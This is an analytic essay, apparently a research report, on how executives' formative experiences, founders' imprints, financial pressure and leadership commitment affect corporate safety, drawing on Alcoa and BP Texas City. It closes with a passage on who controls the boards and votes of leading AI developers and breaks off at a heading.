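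The finance chief, rather than the CEO, may have made these financing decisions. A bold CEO might also hire a bold finance chief, and Malmendier and colleagues had no data on finance chiefs' backgrounds. They think the CEO usually makes the final decision, because only the CEO can call off a share issue at the last moment.

*The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* (Schoar, Yeung and Zuo, 2020) followed managers from firm to firm and measured beta, which is how strongly a firm's shares move with the whole market. Managers who had started work in a recession were associated with a beta 0.24 lower than other managers were. If the market falls by 10%, a share with a beta 0.24 lower tends to fall by 2.4 percentage points less. When managers are ranked by their estimated effect on beta, 0.24 is about two-thirds of the gap between the manager a quarter of the way up and the one three-quarters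 of the way up. Managers' estimated effects were also stronger in smaller firms and in firms without an independent board, as the theory of managerial discretion predicts. But other researchers got equally strong results from the same method after assigning managers to firms at random in the data, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Schoar and colleagues describe better evidence that CEOs affect their firms. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) used CEOs' stays in hospital to see what happens when a CEO is suddenly less involved, and found significant effects on investment and profitability. Selection can't easily explain these effects, because a board doesn't choose when its CEO falls ill. However, they don't show that CEOs' childhoods affect how firms behave.

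Even if all four premises hold, a CEO who is careful with money may not be careful about accidents. The recession CEOs spent less on plant and equipment, research and overheads, and at a chemical company those budgets might pay for safer valves, the search for a better tank and the inspectors. Their caution protects the firm from running out of cash, but it could easily leave the neighbours worse off. A CEO who lived through an extreme disaster might be different, because she has seen people die and not just businesses fail. But Bernile and colleagues measured only her firm's finances. It held about 2 cents more cash per dollar of assets than the firm of a CEO with no exposure, which might at least help it keep paying for maintenance in a bad year.

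### Choosing which experiences to test

A person's life contains a huge number of experiences, and researchers have tried many of them. Besides those above, the studies that Bernile and colleagues and Malmendier and Tate list cover marriage, pilot's licences, MBA degrees, personal frugality and work in a particular industry. Each can be compared with debt, investment, takeovers, fraud or CSR. If a researcher tests 20 experiences that have no effect at all, using the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one will look significant is

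$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

When journals publish only positive results, many of the published findings can be false. Suppose researchers test 100 experiences, of which 10 affect executives' appetite for risk, and each study has an even chance of detecting a real effect. They will find about 5 of the real effects. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about 4.5 of the 90 experiences with no effect will also appear to have one. Nearly half of the published findings would be false, even if every researcher did the statistics correctly.

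Flexible theories make this worse because they can explain almost any result. A disaster could plausibly make a child fearful or confident, and the army could teach boldness or discipline. Malmendier and colleagues tried to limit their choice of experiences by requiring that each be a major event, affect a large share of the CEOs, and already have a known link with people's later beliefs or preferences. The Depression and military service easily meet these criteria, but a pilot's licence would not, since few CEOs have one.

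Researchers also have to decide how to measure an experience. The University of Oregon's *Building the Risk-Loving CEO*, a summary of the disaster study, defines a mild disaster as one with less than \$10,000 of property damage and no more than one death. The published article instead divides CEOs by deaths per resident. Bernile and colleagues got similar results when they moved the boundary of the extreme group to the top 5% or 15%, and when they used economic damage instead of deaths, so these choices probably didn't produce the finding.

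They also gave each CEO a random birthplace and repeated the analysis 500 times. About 5% of the estimates were significant at the 5% level, as expected by chance. That is reassuring, because studies of managers' styles did badly on the same kind of test. However, the test can't show how many other experiences somebody tried before settling on disasters. The agreement among many outcomes is also weaker evidence than it looks. A firm that borrows more will usually have a lower credit rating, higher interest costs and a more volatile share price, so these are partly the same result counted several times.

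New data would be a better check. The disaster study ends in 2012, and hundreds of large US firms have changed CEO since then. Researchers could publish their definitions of moderate and extreme exposure, and the outcomes they intend to examine, before looking up where the new CEOs grew up.

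## How founders leave a lasting mark on their firms

A flood in childhood or a first job in a recession may leave a lasting mark on an executive, and many researchers believe that firms have formative periods too. They call the mark an imprint. The idea goes back to the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who argued in 1965 that organisations keep features of the time when they were founded. If he was right, a founder's beliefs could still affect what a firm spends long after she has sold her shares and retired.

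### What counts as an imprint

Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik proposed a definition in 2013 that has three parts:

1. **A sensitive period.** For a short time, usually around its founding, an organisation is unusually open to influence.
2. **A match.** During that time it takes on features that reflect the conditions around it.
3. **Persistence.** It keeps those features after the conditions have changed.

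Suppose a chemist starts a company soon after a fatal leak at another firm, when no insurer will cover a plant without a safety inspector on every shift. She hires the inspectors and later promotes several of them to run plants. Twenty years on, she has retired and insurers no longer require inspectors. If the company still has one on every shift because its managers can't imagine running a plant any other way, the practice is an imprint. If insurers still required them, the company would just be responding to its present situation.

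Founders make the choices during the sensitive period, though the definition doesn't mention them. Burton (2001), in *The Company They Keep*, points out that a new firm has no earlier decisions or policies to limit those choices, so the choices come directly from the founders' ideas about how to run an organisation.

### Asking founders what they had in mind

Much of the evidence comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, a study of young technology firms in Silicon Valley. In 1994, Baron, Burton and Hannan identified 676 firms that were no more than ten years old and had at least ten employees (*The Road Taken*, 1996). They approached 250 of them, and 100 agreed to take part. Later rounds brought the total to 173.

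Interviewers asked a founder of each firm whether they had started with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind", and asked the current CEO the same question about the present. Roughly two-thirds of the founders in the first round could describe some kind of model. Others said they had none, including one who called models "a source of failure for start-ups".

The researchers sorted the answers by what would keep employees at the firm, how the founder meant to choose them, and how the founder meant to control their work. This gave 36 possible combinations, but five of them covered 57% of the 154 firms that Burton could classify.

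| Model | Why employees stay | How the firm chooses them | What controls their work | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills | Colleagues and culture | 32.5% |
| Star | Interesting work | Long-term potential | Professional standards | 8.4% |
| Commitment | Love of the company | Fit with the culture | Colleagues and culture | 7.1% |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Skills | Formal procedures | 5.2% |
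| Autocracy | Money | Skills | The boss's direct supervision | 3.9% |

The engineering model may be less common than the table suggests, because when a founder gave no clear priority, Baron, Hannan and Burton recorded the answer that fitted that model (*Labor Pains*, 2001).

These models contain both beliefs and values. The idea that people work hardest for money is a belief about employees, while wanting the company to feel like a family may simply be a value. The models also reflect where founders came from. Founders chose the star model, which resembles a university department, in 42.3% of firms in medical technology and research but in only 1.6% of other firms. This fits the second part of the definition, but it also makes it harder to tell whether a star firm's later development was due to its founder or its field.

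### What the founder's model predicted

According to Burton, founders' models predicted when firms went public, when they moved to a non-founder CEO, how many managers and administrators they employed, and how bureaucratic they became. The staffing result is the most interesting for imprinting because Baron and colleagues report from their earlier article that a firm's administrative staffing at the time of the study was strongly related to its founder's original model but not to the current CEO's.

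Founders were describing the past from memory and might have adjusted their stories to fit how the firm turned out. Baron and colleagues reply, fairly convincingly, that if founders had done this, the CEO's account of the present should have matched the present firm better than the founder's account of the past did, but it didn't.

But the typical firm was only six years old when the researchers first visited it. Administrators hired in the second year may well still be there in the sixth, even if a new CEO would not have hired them. The result shows that early choices are slow to undo, but not that they last for decades or outlive the conditions that produced them.

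### What happened when firms changed the model

Baron and colleagues also collected yearly staff turnover, the share of employees who leave, from 101 of the firms for 1991 to 1995. They compared it with how many of the three dimensions had changed between the founder's model and the CEO's. Their simplest estimate was

$$\sqrt{T} = 2.594 + 0.660\,n$$

where $T$ is turnover in per cent and $n$ is the number of dimensions that changed. A firm that kept its founder's model would have turnover of about 7% a year. With one change the figure is about 11%, with two 15%, and with all three 21%. (Baron and colleagues put the gap between none and three at only 3.92 percentage points, but they squared the difference between the two square roots instead of squaring each one and then subtracting.) The association remained strong when they controlled for firms' size, age, industry and funding.

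The employees who left seem to have been the long-serving ones. For each dimension of the model that changed, the share of staff who had been at the firm for five years or more was about 4.6 points lower. Turnover was also higher in years when the CEO changed. Most of that difference disappeared once Baron and colleagues accounted for changes in the model, which suggests that employees minded a new CEO much less than new terms of employment.

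The researchers did not know when each firm had changed its model, so high turnover might have come first and prompted the change. In *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) avoided this problem by first recording the changes and then following 154 of the firms until June 2001, by which time 28 had failed. Firms that had changed their founder's model were about three times as likely to fail in any given period. Hiring an outsider as CEO made no appreciable difference to the risk of failure.

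Running short of money could still explain why some firms both changed how they managed employees and failed. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) quotes Hannan as saying that firms frequently make such changes to cut costs. Interviews with founders and CEOs suggested that some did so under pressure from investors when cash was short. Hannan and colleagues controlled for revenue and venture capital, but neither measures how close a firm is to running out of cash.

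None of the firms founded on the commitment model failed, but there were only about 11 of them. If each had the average 18% chance of failing, all 11 would survive about 11% of the time by luck alone.

### Imprint or continuing authority

A founder who still runs the firm can tell people what to do without relying on an imprint. Baron and colleagues found that 57% of the firms still led by a founder had kept the original model on all three dimensions, compared with 23% of the firms led by someone else. In the 2006 data, 63 of the 96 firms without an outside CEO had kept it, but only 18 of the 60 with one. Much of a founder's apparently lasting mark therefore seems to depend on the founder still being there.

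Parts of the founder's model appear to survive under later CEOs. Among the firms led by someone other than a founder, 60% had kept at least two of the three dimensions. A few of those matches must be coincidence, since some answers were common among founders and CEOs alike. Boards may also have picked successors who already shared the founder's ideas, in which case the successors' own beliefs sustained the model.

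Baron and colleagues also expected turnover to be lower where the first CEO had been at the firm longer, because that CEO had more time to establish a model and a supporting culture. They found only weak evidence of this, and the association was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for changes in the model.

Better evidence would come from cases where the two explanations predict different outcomes. Suppose the chemist who put an inspector on every shift dies suddenly and her heirs sell all their shares. If the inspectors are still there ten years later, and neither the law nor insurers require them, her authority can't be the reason. If she had instead retired but kept 60% of the votes, we would learn little from the inspectors still being there, because a CEO who dismissed them might lose his job.

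It would also help to study founders who change their minds. If the chemist decides that electronic sensors are better than inspectors and the inspectors are gone within a year, the firm was following her current beliefs rather than its own past. If her managers resist for years, her earlier beliefs have left a mark on the firm that she can't easily remove. There is a hint of this in the Stanford data, where changing the model tended to raise turnover more when the first CEO was still in charge, although the difference was not quite statistically significant. Baron and colleagues suggest that a founder who changes the terms is a constant reminder of how far the firm has moved from what it originally offered employees.

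Baron and colleagues point out that most studies of the CEO effect cannot detect a founder's imprint, because the constant they give each firm absorbs the effects of how it was founded. Researchers therefore credit a founder's lasting influence to the firm. For example, founders who had left may have caused some of the variation in profits that Crossland and Hambrick attributed to firms.

### Management in founder-led firms

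A founder's influence isn't always good for the firm. Bennett, Lawrence and Sadun (2017), in *Are Founder CEOs Good Managers?*, studied 13,436 manufacturers in 32 countries, with 50 to 5,000 employees each. Interviewers phoned plant managers and scored each firm from 1 to 5 on 18 management practices, such as how it tracks production, sets targets and deals with poor performance. The managers did not know anyone was scoring their answers.

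Firms that a founder both owned and ran scored 2.52 on average for their management practices, compared with 2.95 for other firms. Within countries, differences in factors such as size, age, industry, employees' education and who conducted the interview accounted for about two-thirds of the gap, and the rest remained unexplained. Better practices were associated with higher productivity in founder-led firms as much as in others, so founders don't seem to have had another way of managing that made these practices unnecessary.

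If poor management were a lasting imprint of the founder, it should persist after the founder stops running the firm. Bennett and colleagues followed 167 firms that stopped being both owned and run by their founder between surveys. These firms' management scores rose significantly, while scores at other firms that changed owners hardly moved. The largest average rise came where the founder remained the main owner but an outsider became CEO. This suggests that poor management stems from the founder's active role rather than from ownership or the firm's origins.

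Bennett and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect. A founder may step aside just when the firm is ready for more formal systems. Still, the contrast with the Stanford firms suggests that founders' imprints may be stronger in what people expect of a firm than in its everyday procedures. A new CEO can introduce a weekly production report without breaking any promise, but employees who joined a company because it felt like a family may leave if it stops feeling like one.

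The survey also suggests that good intentions may not be enough to make a firm cautious. Plant managers in founder-led firms tended to overrate how well their firms were run. Interviewers scored these firms lower than other firms whose managers had given them the same rating. A founder might care a great deal about leaks and pay for plenty of inspectors, yet run a company that doesn't keep track of what the inspectors find.

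### Whether founding commitments survive growth and investors

The Stanford interviews were about employment, so they don't directly test whether a founding social mission lasts. The closest thing to such a mission is the commitment model, in which the founder offers employees something like membership of a family. In Hannan and colleagues' data, 7 of the 11 firms founded on this model still had it when the researchers interviewed the CEO. The other four had moved to combinations outside the five main types, and none had become a bureaucracy. One founder, who admired how Hewlett-Packard treated its staff, told Baron and colleagues that "we are still pretty much like family" and described trying to preserve this as the company grew.

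Other firms moved away from their founders' models as they grew and took outside money. Hannan told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that bureaucratic and autocratic models work better as a company gets larger, but that switching to them from a star or commitment model is dangerous. Of the 49 firms founded on the engineering model, 12 had become bureaucracies. Firms whose CEO favoured bureaucracy were more likely to have venture capital, and had usually had it for longer. Venture capitalists may have pushed for formal procedures, or they may have preferred firms already moving towards them.

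A stock-market listing can weaken a shared purpose even if no new shareholder demands a change. The head of a biotechnology instruments company told Baron and colleagues that everyone had worked for six years towards going public. Management worried about what would motivate people once they could sell their shares. It was looking for a new goal because growth of 25% to 30% a year wasn't exciting enough. But the old goal was financial, and employees who had joined for a social purpose might have reacted differently.

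A commitment to employees is also protected by the fact that skilled staff can leave if the firm breaks it, and replacing them is expensive. A chemical plant's neighbours can't put that pressure on the firm, and if a new CEO removes the inspectors from the night shift, they may not find out until there is a leak. A founder's promise to them is therefore more likely to last if many employees joined because of it and would leave if the firm broke it, or if the founder keeps enough votes to enforce it herself.

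## Leadership commitment and safety in hazardous industries

A founder who promises to protect a plant's neighbours relies on other people to keep the promise. A supervisor deciding whether to shut down a leaking tank will act on what he thinks his managers want and on whether the plant has the money and staff for the repair. Researchers have studied both influences in factories, mines and refineries. Most of them counted injuries rather than measuring spending on safety, which is hard to observe from outside a firm.

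### What workers think their managers want

Safety climate is employees' perception of their employer's safety policies, procedures and practices. One part of it is management commitment to safety, which *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) defines as how far people perceive that managers value safety and support it in what they say and do. Researchers usually measure it by asking workers whether they agree with statements about their managers, for instance that their manager would accept a late delivery rather than skip an inspection. Because the scores depend on workers' perceptions, a CEO who talks about safety without caring about it might score higher than one who worries about explosions but never mentions them.

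Christian and colleagues pooled the results of 90 studies of safety at work in a meta-analysis. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, pooled studies that made clear whether the injuries came before or after the survey. The table shows how closely management commitment correlated with safe behaviour and with injuries. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

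| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Compared across | Correlation with management commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | Safe behaviour | Individuals | 0.40 |
| Christian and colleagues | Safe behaviour | Groups | 0.51 |
| Christian and colleagues | Accidents and injuries | Individuals | −0.21 |
| Christian and colleagues | Accidents and injuries | Groups | −0.36 |
| Beus and colleagues | Injuries after the survey | Groups | −0.30 |
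| Beus and colleagues | Injuries before the survey | Groups | −0.22 |
| Beus and colleagues | Injuries before the survey | Individuals | −0.12 |

A correlation of −0.30 is useful but far from decisive. If commitment and injuries both followed bell curves, about 60% of the groups with above-average commitment would have fewer injuries than average, compared with 40% of the other groups. The correlations with behaviour are larger, probably in part because accidents depend on luck, and a careless worker can go years without getting hurt.

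Later researchers have treated the relationship as established. *How is safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) calls safety climate a robust predictor of safety outcomes, citing several meta-analyses, including these two. It then examines what produces safety climate.

### Surveys before and after accidents

If a worker reports both her managers' commitment and her own behaviour, the two answers may agree because of her mood or because she wants to seem consistent. This problem is widespread. Workers supplied 92% of the measures of behaviour and injuries in the comparisons between individuals that Christian and colleagues used to test for it.

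For injuries, though, it doesn't seem to have inflated the results. Safety climate as a whole had a correlation of −0.20 with injuries in medical and official records, and only −0.13 with injuries that workers reported themselves. There were too few independent records of individuals' behaviour to run a similar check, so the 0.40 in the table may well be too high.

A worker who has just seen a colleague break an arm may decide that her managers don't care about safety, and a survey taken afterwards would then pick up the effect of the injury on her opinion. Beus and colleagues found that, across groups, injuries predicted later safety climate (a correlation of −0.29) about as well as safety climate predicted later injuries (−0.24). Management commitment predicted later injuries (−0.30) somewhat better than earlier injuries predicted it (−0.22), but both estimates are imprecise, so the difference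 could be due to chance.

Even when workers are surveyed before the injuries happen, a third factor could cause both their answers and the injuries. Suppose one plant has old machines that hurt people every year and another has new ones. Workers at the first plant will probably think less of their managers, and more of them will get hurt next year, even if the managers at both plants are equally committed. Some questionnaires add to this problem because they include a question about how dangerous the job is and count the answer as part of the safety climate.

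Beus and colleagues also found that workers' ratings of managers' safety practices, as opposed to managers' commitment, hardly predicted later injuries, with a correlation of −0.09. That estimate comes from only six samples and is too uncertain to show that practices don't matter. But it suggests caution about the stronger result for commitment, which rests on ten samples and 431 groups. Safety climate also predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over longer periods, so a survey this year is of little use for predicting accidents five years from now.

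The main limitation of these surveys for predicting what a firm will do is that "management" could mean anyone from a supervisor to the CEO, and nobody asked the CEOs what they believed. Suppose a CEO's real commitment has a correlation of 0.5 with the commitment workers perceive, and affects injuries only through that perception. Since perceived commitment has a correlation of −0.30 with injuries, the CEO's real commitment would have a correlation of 0.5 × −0.30 = −0.15, which is about 2% of the variation in injuries. The correlation could be stronger if a CEO also affects safety in ways that workers don't notice, such as by approving the budget for new valves.

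### Falls and explosions

Engineers distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety means preventing accidents that usually hurt one person, such as falls, cuts and burns, with measures like handrails and gloves. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic leaks by keeping dangerous materials and energy under control, which depends on things like pressure valves, alarms and maintenance.

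A firm can reduce minor injuries while neglecting the risk of a major accident. Suppose that each year a chemical plant has 20 injuries from falls and a 1 in 1,000 chance of an explosion. Its manager starts a ladder safety campaign and postpones valve repairs. Falls drop to 10 a year, and the chance of an explosion rises to 1 in 100. In 99 years out of 100, there will be no explosion, and the plant's injury record will look better than before.

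On 23 March 2005, an accident at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170 (Department of Energy, 2007). The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, urged BP to set up an independent review. BP's board appointed 11 experts under James Baker, a former secretary of state, and they published their report two years after the accident (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

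The panel concluded that BP had emphasised personal safety before the accident and had significantly improved its injury rates. CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety* reported that the panel thought BP had mistaken those improvements for a sign that its process safety was acceptable. The panel also found a lack of "effective process safety leadership" at the highest levels of the company, as quoted in EHS Today's *Panel Finds BP Lacking in Safety Leadership* (2007).

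Investigators tend to find faults after a disaster because they know the outcome, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board notes that the panel found "material deficiencies" at all five of BP's US refineries, not only at Texas City. BP paid for the review, which makes the criticism more credible. However, the panel did not compare BP with its competitors, so it can't show that the leaders of companies with fewer disasters behaved differently.

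The case shows how executives can be wrong about safety without being indifferent to it. An executive who saw injury rates fall every year had reason to think the refineries were getting safer. She could have cared a great deal about safety and still failed to spend money on the right things. Asking executives how much they valued safety would not have revealed the problem, but asking how they knew the refineries were safe might have.

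It also limits what the surveys of workers can show, since falls and cuts are much more common than explosions and make up most of the injuries in a typical study. The same limit applies to the finding that firms with overconfident CEOs have fewer industrial accidents. For hazards with few or no precedents, including the worst ones that AI developers worry about, there may be no accident record.

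### Debt, cash and the price of metal

Managers who care about safety may still lack the money for it. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) tested whether firms cut back on safety when money is tight. They found that injury rates rose with a firm's debt. Injury rates also rose when cash flow suddenly fell and declined when it suddenly improved. Firms with a lot of debt may differ from others in many ways, so the sudden changes in cash flow are better evidence that money itself matters.

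Cohn and Wardlaw also found that firms were worth substantially less when their injury rates were higher. If so, cutting safety to save money is a bad choice even for shareholders. A firm that is short of cash may do it anyway because the bill for new valves is due this month, while the injuries would come later, if at all.

Lenders can add to the pressure. Loan agreements usually contain conditions, called covenants, such as a limit on total debt. Breaking one gives the lender more power over how the firm is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplace safety got worse after such violations, and attributes this to the cost-cutting that creditors impose. A CEO in this position has less discretion, so her concern for safety should matter less.

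However, more money doesn't always make a workplace safer. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) studied metal mines in the United States, using changes in world metal prices, which no single mine could control. When the price of a mine's metal rose, injuries and safety violations increased substantially. But when a mine received more cash without a rise in its metal's price, injuries fell.

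The difference is what it costs to stop work. Suppose a mine earns \$20,000 an hour, so a safety inspection that stops work for two hours costs \$40,000. If a price boom doubles the mine's earnings, the same inspection costs \$80,000. The mine can afford more inspections than before, but it also has more reason to skip them. Now suppose the owner also has a gold mine, and the gold price rises instead. The owner has more money to spend on safety at the first mine, where an inspection still costs \$40,000. Charles and colleagues found that the incentive to keep working usually outweighed the effect of the extra cash.

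### Meeting the forecast

Listed companies are under pressure every quarter to meet stock analysts' earnings forecasts. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), the researchers' own summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives the example of eBay, whose share price fell 22% when it missed a forecast by one cent. A manager who expects to fall just short might postpone maintenance or ask everyone to work faster.

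Caskey and Ozel (2017) tested this in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*. They used injury records that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, collected from individual factories and shops between 2002 and 2011. According to an article reposted by Metroforensics (2017), they had 35,350 yearly records from 868 firms. They compared firms that met or just beat analysts' forecasts with firms that missed the forecasts or beat them comfortably.

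OHS Insider reports that about one worker in 24 suffered an injury or illness each year at firms that only just met analysts' earnings forecasts, compared with one in 27 at other firms. For a firm with 10,000 workers, that means about 46 more injured or ill workers a year. After controlling for other firm characteristics, Caskey and Ozel estimate that the rate was 5% to 15% higher at the firms that only just met forecasts.

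Injuries were highest at firms that had the most reason to squeeze out a little more profit, and they coincided with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending. Including firms on both sides of the target helps rule out two other explanations. If poor finances alone caused the injuries, firms that missed their forecasts should have had the most, and if the cause were simply a busy year, firms that beat their forecasts comfortably should have. Still, the study can't show that a manager at any particular firm knowingly traded safety for earnings.

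Analysts may also improve safety. Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found lower injury rates at firms that more analysts followed. These firms also invested more in safety, and their managers were more likely to discuss it on earnings calls. The two findings are compatible if analysts make a bad safety record harder to hide all year, but also set a target that tempts managers to cut corners on safety when they are about to miss it.

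### After a buyout

If pressure from the stock market causes injuries, taking a firm off the market should reduce them. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) used a government survey of injuries at individual workplaces to study listed US companies bought by private equity firms, which aim to improve companies and resell them. After the buyouts, injury rates fell by 11% to 15% and stayed lower, according to the University of Georgia's *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces*. OSHA also recorded fewer safety violations.

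This is surprising because private equity firms usually pay for a company partly by having it take on debt, which Cohn and Wardlaw had found to increase injuries. Something else about the buyouts must have more than offset the effect of the debt. In their 2018 draft, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw found no similar decline at companies that were already private when private equity firms bought them. If better management by the new owners were the whole explanation, those companies should have improved too. They also linked the decline at listed companies to relief from pressure for short-term results.

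Buyers might also make a company look safer than it is by cutting dangerous jobs or discouraging workers from reporting injuries. But most of the job cuts came at workplaces that already had few injuries, and in the draft the fall in injuries was not related to the size of the cuts. Selection is harder to rule out, because private equity firms choose what to buy and may prefer companies whose safety they can easily improve. They also have a financial reason to improve it, since companies with larger falls in injuries were more likely to return to the stock market later.

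These studies show that debt, cash and earnings targets affect injuries at the average firm, but they don't show whether a CEO who cares more about safety would resist the same pressure. To find out, researchers would have to measure CEOs' commitment to safety before a cash shortage and compare how their firms' injury rates changed.

### Paul O'Neill at Alcoa

Paul O'Neill, who became chief executive of the aluminium company Alcoa in 1987, is the usual example of a leader who did resist it. Hicks (2025) recounts that when Alcoa's managers proudly told him their rate of injuries that made someone miss a day or more of work was well below the industry average, he answered that it wasn't good enough. O'Neill and his managers agreed about the number, so they seem to have differed in what they valued. But he also held an unusual belief about what was possible. He told AHRQ PSNet in an interview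 that he had learned from the chemical company DuPont that people didn't need to get hurt at work, even in a supposedly dangerous industry.

ISHN's *How many CEOs have you heard say that?* reports a speech in which O'Neill gave the rate as 1.86 cases per 100 workers in 1987 and 0.14 in February 2001, shortly after he left, which is a fall of 92%.

O'Neill may not have caused all of the decline in Alcoa's injury rate. By his account, Alcoa was already in about the top 20% of companies for avoiding injuries when he arrived, so it presumably had decent safety systems to build on. The Conference Board (2003) also found a steady decline in accidents at leading US companies. But even if Alcoa's rate would have halved anyway, to 0.93, the further fall to 0.14 would still be 85%, so it seems likely that something unusual happened there.

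The popular version of the story is less reliable. Charles Duhigg's bestseller *The Power of Habit*, which Values-Driven Achievement quotes, claims that almost every Alcoa plant had at least one accident a week before O'Neill arrived. At 1.86 cases per 100 workers a year, a plant would need about 2,800 workers to have one lost-workday injury a week, so Duhigg must have been counting many milder accidents. He also notes that Alcoa's yearly profit was five times larger when O'Neill retired, but profits depend on much besides safety, including the price of aluminium.

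O'Neill wanted Alcoa's injury reports to name the people who had been hurt, so that their colleagues would think of them as people and not as a rate. EHS Today (2013) reports that Alcoa's lawyers disliked this. He also dealt severely with concealment. *How Paul O'Neill Fought For Safety At Alcoa* (Burkus, 2020) describes an executive who kept an accident in Mexico secret while plants were trying to keep their accident rates at zero. O'Neill heard of it only because a local nun raised it at a shareholders' meeting, which she could attend because her order had bought 50 shares. He sent a team to investigate, and the executive lost his job.

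The Alcoa case shows that a CEO who persists with a safety goal for more than a decade can preside over a very large fall in injuries at a big industrial company without ruining it. It doesn't show how often this works, because people tell the story for its good outcome. If 50 other CEOs had announced the same goal and achieved little, few business books would mention them. Alcoa's figures are also for personal injuries, which were improving at BP as well.

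### How concern becomes protection

A leader's concern for safety protects people only if it changes something in the plant, and the best evidence is that it can do this through spending. Injury rates fall when firms have more cash, so a CEO who gives safety a budget that other departments can't take from in a bad quarter would probably prevent some injuries. At BP, though, it also mattered which hazards the money went to.

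Spending on safety does little good if nobody dares to stop work. The mining study suggests that people get hurt most when stopping is most expensive, and Christian and colleagues found that groups under more work pressure had more accidents, with a correlation of 0.33. A CEO can't decide every stoppage herself, but she can let supervisors shut down equipment without asking anyone and make sure they don't suffer for it when the problem turns out to be minor. None of these studies compared plants that gave supervisors this authority with plants that didn't, so its value is inferred from the findings on work pressure.

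Bad news also has to reach someone who can act on it. In Mexico, a nun who owned 50 shares had to deliver it. After Texas City, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board called on BP to appoint a director with process safety expertise, improve its incident reporting system and use new safety indicators. A safety manager who reports to the head of production may find it hard to tell the board that production should stop. Beus and colleagues found fewer later injuries in groups where workers rated safety reporting more highly (−0.30), though this finding rests on only three samples.

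Pay is the riskiest of these tools. In a draft paper, Bradley and colleagues found that firms with more analysts were more likely to put safety clauses in their CEOs' pay contracts, and that those firms had fewer injuries, but the clauses may have reflected attention to safety rather than caused it. A bonus for low injury rates also rewards people for not reporting injuries. Beus and colleagues cite a government audit which suggested that workers fail to report up to two thirds of injuries, partly because they fear punishment or losing incentives. It is safer to reward work that an outsider can check, such as inspecting valves on time. A bonus based on injury rates could have paid out at BP's refineries in the years before the explosion.

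## Who controls AI developers, and what is known of their spending on safety

Paul O'Neill could insist on safety at Alcoa for more than a decade because the board kept him in the job and he had the authority to dismiss an executive who hid an accident. Whether the head of an AI developer could do the same depends on who can overrule or dismiss them. Forecasting a developer's safety spending also requires knowing what it spends now, and the companies have published little about that.

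### Who can replace the chief executive

The table covers five leading developers as of late 2026, ordered roughly by how much formal freedom the head of each has, from most to least.

| Developer | Who runs it | Who can replace that person | Stock market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, founder | A board that depends on Zuckerberg's own votes | Listed since 2012 |
| xAI, part of SpaceX | Elon Musk, founder | SpaceX's board | SpaceX listed in June 2026 |
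| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, co-founder | A board of seven, four of whom an independent trust elects | Listed in November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, co-founder | A board that a non-profit foundation appoints | Preparing to list |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, co-founder | The management of its parent company, Alphabet | Alphabet listed since 2004 |

Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes, because his shares carry ten votes each and most others carry one. The two percentages come from a Fortune headline that ran beside an unrelated article, Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (2026). Meta's directors could dismiss him, but he could then replace them. Other shareholders have had little success in pressing him. For years Meta resisted shareholders who tried to raise issues such as children's safety at annual meetings, and in August 2026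 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion over concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI, which makes the Grok models, in February 2026. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), and The Straits Times reports that the listing concentrated power with Musk. He is probably about as free as Zuckerberg to decide what his company spends, though he also has to fund rockets and satellites.

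### Anthropic's trust and its seven founders

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides control between two groups. A Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document US companies file before listing. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust chooses four of the seven directors. That majority should be enough to dismiss a CEO. The seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The public can buy ordinary shares but can't outvote either group.

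Each founder has one vote on how to use the special share, so Amodei needs three of the others to agree with him. This may not restrain him much, since the seven left OpenAI together in 2020 and probably agree on a good deal. The founders could also keep control after giving up most of their financial interest in the share price. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that a founder can sell or give away up to 98% of the stock held at the listing before losing the vote. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts Amodei's holding at about 245 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83, so he could keep his vote with only about $400 million of stock.

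The trust appoints directors to Anthropic's board. Anthropic announced that the trust had chosen Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). But the commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, believes the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

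### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

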